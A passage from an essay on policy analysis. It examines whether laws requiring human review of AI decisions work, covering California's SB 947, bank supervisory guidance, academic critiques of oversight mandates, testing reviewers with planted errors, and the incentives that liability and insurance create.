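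The official summary in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) gives a starting date of 1 July 2027 and a civil penalty of $500 per violation. If a proper check takes four hours of a manager's time at $60 an hour, it costs $240. The penalty alone would then justify the check only if the employer had at least a 48 percent chance of being penalised for skipping it. A wrongful dismissal suit could cost far more, but legislators removed a provision that would have let workers sue for damages under this law. Unions and employers can also explicitly waive the law in a collective agreement.

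The law does make violations easier to discover. An employer that relied primarily on a system must tell the worker so in writing, state that a person corroborated the result, and name someone to contact. The worker can then ask for a description of the data.

California adopted two related rules at about the same time. PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* reports that hospitals and clinics may not let AI replace a licensed professional's judgement. ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026) reports that lawyers may not hand core work entirely to AI. Lawyers already faced court sanctions for filing unchecked AI output.

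### Bank supervisors leave generative AI out

Lee named banking as an industry where the consequences of a bad decision keep people careful. In their 2011 guidance, American bank supervisors told banks to subject their statistical models to "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with the incentives, competence and influence to get a model changed. This is a good definition of effective review, and a signature alone doesn't meet it.

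In April 2026 the supervisors replaced that guidance. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, explains in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the new version leaves out generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The bulletin also states that supervisors will not criticise a bank for not following the guidance. The supervisors plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, which could lead to new guidance.

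Banks still have a general legal duty to operate safely, and many probably apply the old methods to new systems voluntarily. But *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to work out many questions about AI themselves. The guidance would therefore do little to stop a bank that wanted to check its AI agents less.

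### Three criticisms of human oversight laws

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 such policies. He argues that people can't do the job these policies give them, because they defer to algorithms and overrule them at the wrong times. The policies can then do harm, since an agency may adopt a flawed algorithm it would otherwise have had to reject, defend it by pointing to the person who checks it, and blame that person if it harms someone.

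Experiments support much of Green's first claim. Most of the judges who overrode a bail algorithm did worse than the algorithm, and most of the people testing a coding agent approved a dangerous command. But some judges did better, and the Swedish radiologists found more cancers with AI while doing fewer readings. So Green seems right that legislators shouldn't assume oversight works, but whether people can do it well depends on the task. His second claim is harder to test, because nobody can observe which algorithms an agency would have rejected if it couldn't point to a human reviewer.

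Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, make a different criticism, of what they call the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into the trap when they see that an algorithm lacks some human ability, add a person, and assume that the combination will have the strengths of both. In practice the combination also has new problems, such as handovers that go wrong and reviewers who stop paying attention. Crootof, Kaminski and Price don't take a position on whether people or algorithms should make a given decision, and admit that they generally can't agree on it.

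Crootof and colleagues complain that laws rarely specify what the person is there to do. She might be meant to correct errors, justify a decision, treat the affected person with dignity, take responsibility or simply slow the process down. These roles need different people and different conditions. A manager who tells a worker in person that she has been fired may treat her with respect without being able to assess the software behind the decision. Someone who is there to slow the process down can succeed without finding any errors. Cigna's doctors could not have corrected many errors in 1.2 seconds, but they could provide a licensed doctor's approval.

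The AI Act has the same difficulty. *Better together*, an article on oversight and fairness under the Act, finds three purposes that people claim for human oversight: reducing errors and bias, making a person accountable, and bringing empathy and knowledge of individual circumstances to a decision. It concludes that the Act only partly puts these aims into practice.

A reviewer may also be unfairly blamed for a system she barely controlled, a problem Elish calls the "moral crumple zone." In 2018, for instance, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors concluded that Uber was not criminally liable but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

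Federal investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone, so she was partly to blame. They also criticised Uber for failing to guard against drivers losing attention, which is predictable when someone has to watch a machine that usually works. Uber did face some consequences, as it settled with the victim's family and later sold its self-driving business. Still, a law that names a responsible reviewer without giving her time or authority makes this kind of outcome more likely.

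### What could make required review real?

The critics mostly want better rules. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, with public review of both before the agency goes ahead. Crootof and colleagues would have regulators state the person's role and then regulate the whole system around her, including the software's design and the organisation's staffing. They say regulators have done this with some success for railways and nuclear power. Nuclear operators, for example, must show that they have the necessary knowledge before they get a licence. This is harder to require for AI because, as Bodkin and colleagues point out, engineers understand a reactor much better than researchers understand a large AI model.

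Spatola's *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026) warns that oversight could become "procedural theater". In his research, people who got direct answers from an AI relied on it more over time and then missed even obvious errors. He recommends testing whether officials can still detect failures after long exposure to a system, and checking that they have enough time and can really use their right to override it.

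Time is the easiest of these conditions to regulate, but it is expensive. If Cigna's doctors had spent five minutes on each of the 300,000 claims, they would have needed 25,000 hours instead of 100. That is the work of about 78 full-time doctors over the two months. An insurer would probably respond by sending fewer claims to doctors and paying more claims automatically, which might be good for patients. But a minimum time wouldn't guarantee attention, since a doctor can leave a file open while she does something else.

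A regulator could measure how often reviewers catch errors by planting flawed cases among the ones they check. If reviewers caught 25 out of 50, their true detection rate would probably be between 36 and 64 percent. This estimate is imprecise but good enough to distinguish real review from a formality. If the reviewers failed, the organisation could give them more time or training, or stop using the system for those decisions. None of the laws above requires such a test.

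It is also difficult to prove from documents alone that an overseer has real authority. Article 14 of the EU AI Act lets her reject an AI's output, but her employer may still count every rejection against her productivity. An inspector could look at what happened to people who often overrode the system.

### Does liability reward checking or agreement?

Liability could avoid some of these problems, because a court doesn't need to specify in advance how a firm should review. In the rule from the section on costs, liability raises *s*, the share of a loss that the firm bears. A firm that expects to pay for its errors has a reason to check whether its reviewers catch them.

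Liability can have a less helpful effect on individual reviewers. In a 2025 experiment in *NEJM AI*, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked mock jurors to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 73 percent sided with the patient when an AI had flagged the bleed, compared with 50 percent when the AI had missed it too. The radiologist made the same mistake in both cases, but agreeing with the AI gave him some protection. A real trial would involve experts and much more evidence. But if doctors expect juries to react this way, they may defer to an AI's warning even when they think it is wrong.

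The jurors' reaction is fairly reasonable, since a doctor who ignores a good warning is more careless than one who gets none. But patients who sue usually do so over a missed disease, and rarely over an unnecessary scan. A doctor who rightly overrules ten false alarms and wrongly overrules one true alarm may therefore be judged only on the mistake.

European legislators have moved towards making producers liable. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a proposed AI liability directive that would have made it easier for people to prove that someone's fault in using AI had harmed them. But a revised Product Liability Directive, which EU countries must apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. People injured by a defective AI system can claim against its producer without proving negligence. This gives AI companies a stronger reason to make safe systems. The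 directive does less to encourage review by the organisations that use those systems, and it doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as those from a wrongly refused loan.

Insurance can weaken the incentive to review. Suppose a review costs $200 and prevents $500 of losses on average, but insurance covers 90 percent of those losses. The firm then spends $200 to avoid only $50 of its own losses, so it will drop the review unless the insurer requires it or charges more without it. An insurer could in principle require the firm to test its reviewers with planted errors and meet a minimum detection rate. But it is much cheaper to ask on the application form whether the firm has a human in the loop, and a firm with nominal review can truthfully answer yes.

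Some insurers have chosen to avoid the risk. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several, including AIG and W. R. Berkley, had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so. Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for the industry, prepared exclusions for generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026. A report by Gallagher Re and MIT, cited by American Banker, found that standard policies leave significant gaps and that American lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978 percent between 2021 and 2025. But that growth was from a very low base, and many of the suits are about copyright, which has little to do with whether anyone checks a system's output.

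An insurance policy that excludes AI could encourage human review more than one that covers it, because the firm in the example would again save the full $500 by paying for the review. However, a small firm that could not afford a large judgment anyway might take the risk.

Other insurers have started to sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy through Lloyd's of London that pays for certain losses if an AI system performs much worse than it did in an initial assessment. The insurer therefore has to measure the system's accuracy, which many buyers of AI never do. But it doesn't assess the people who check the system's output, and if the AI tests well enough, the insurer may have no reason to care whether anyone reads that output.
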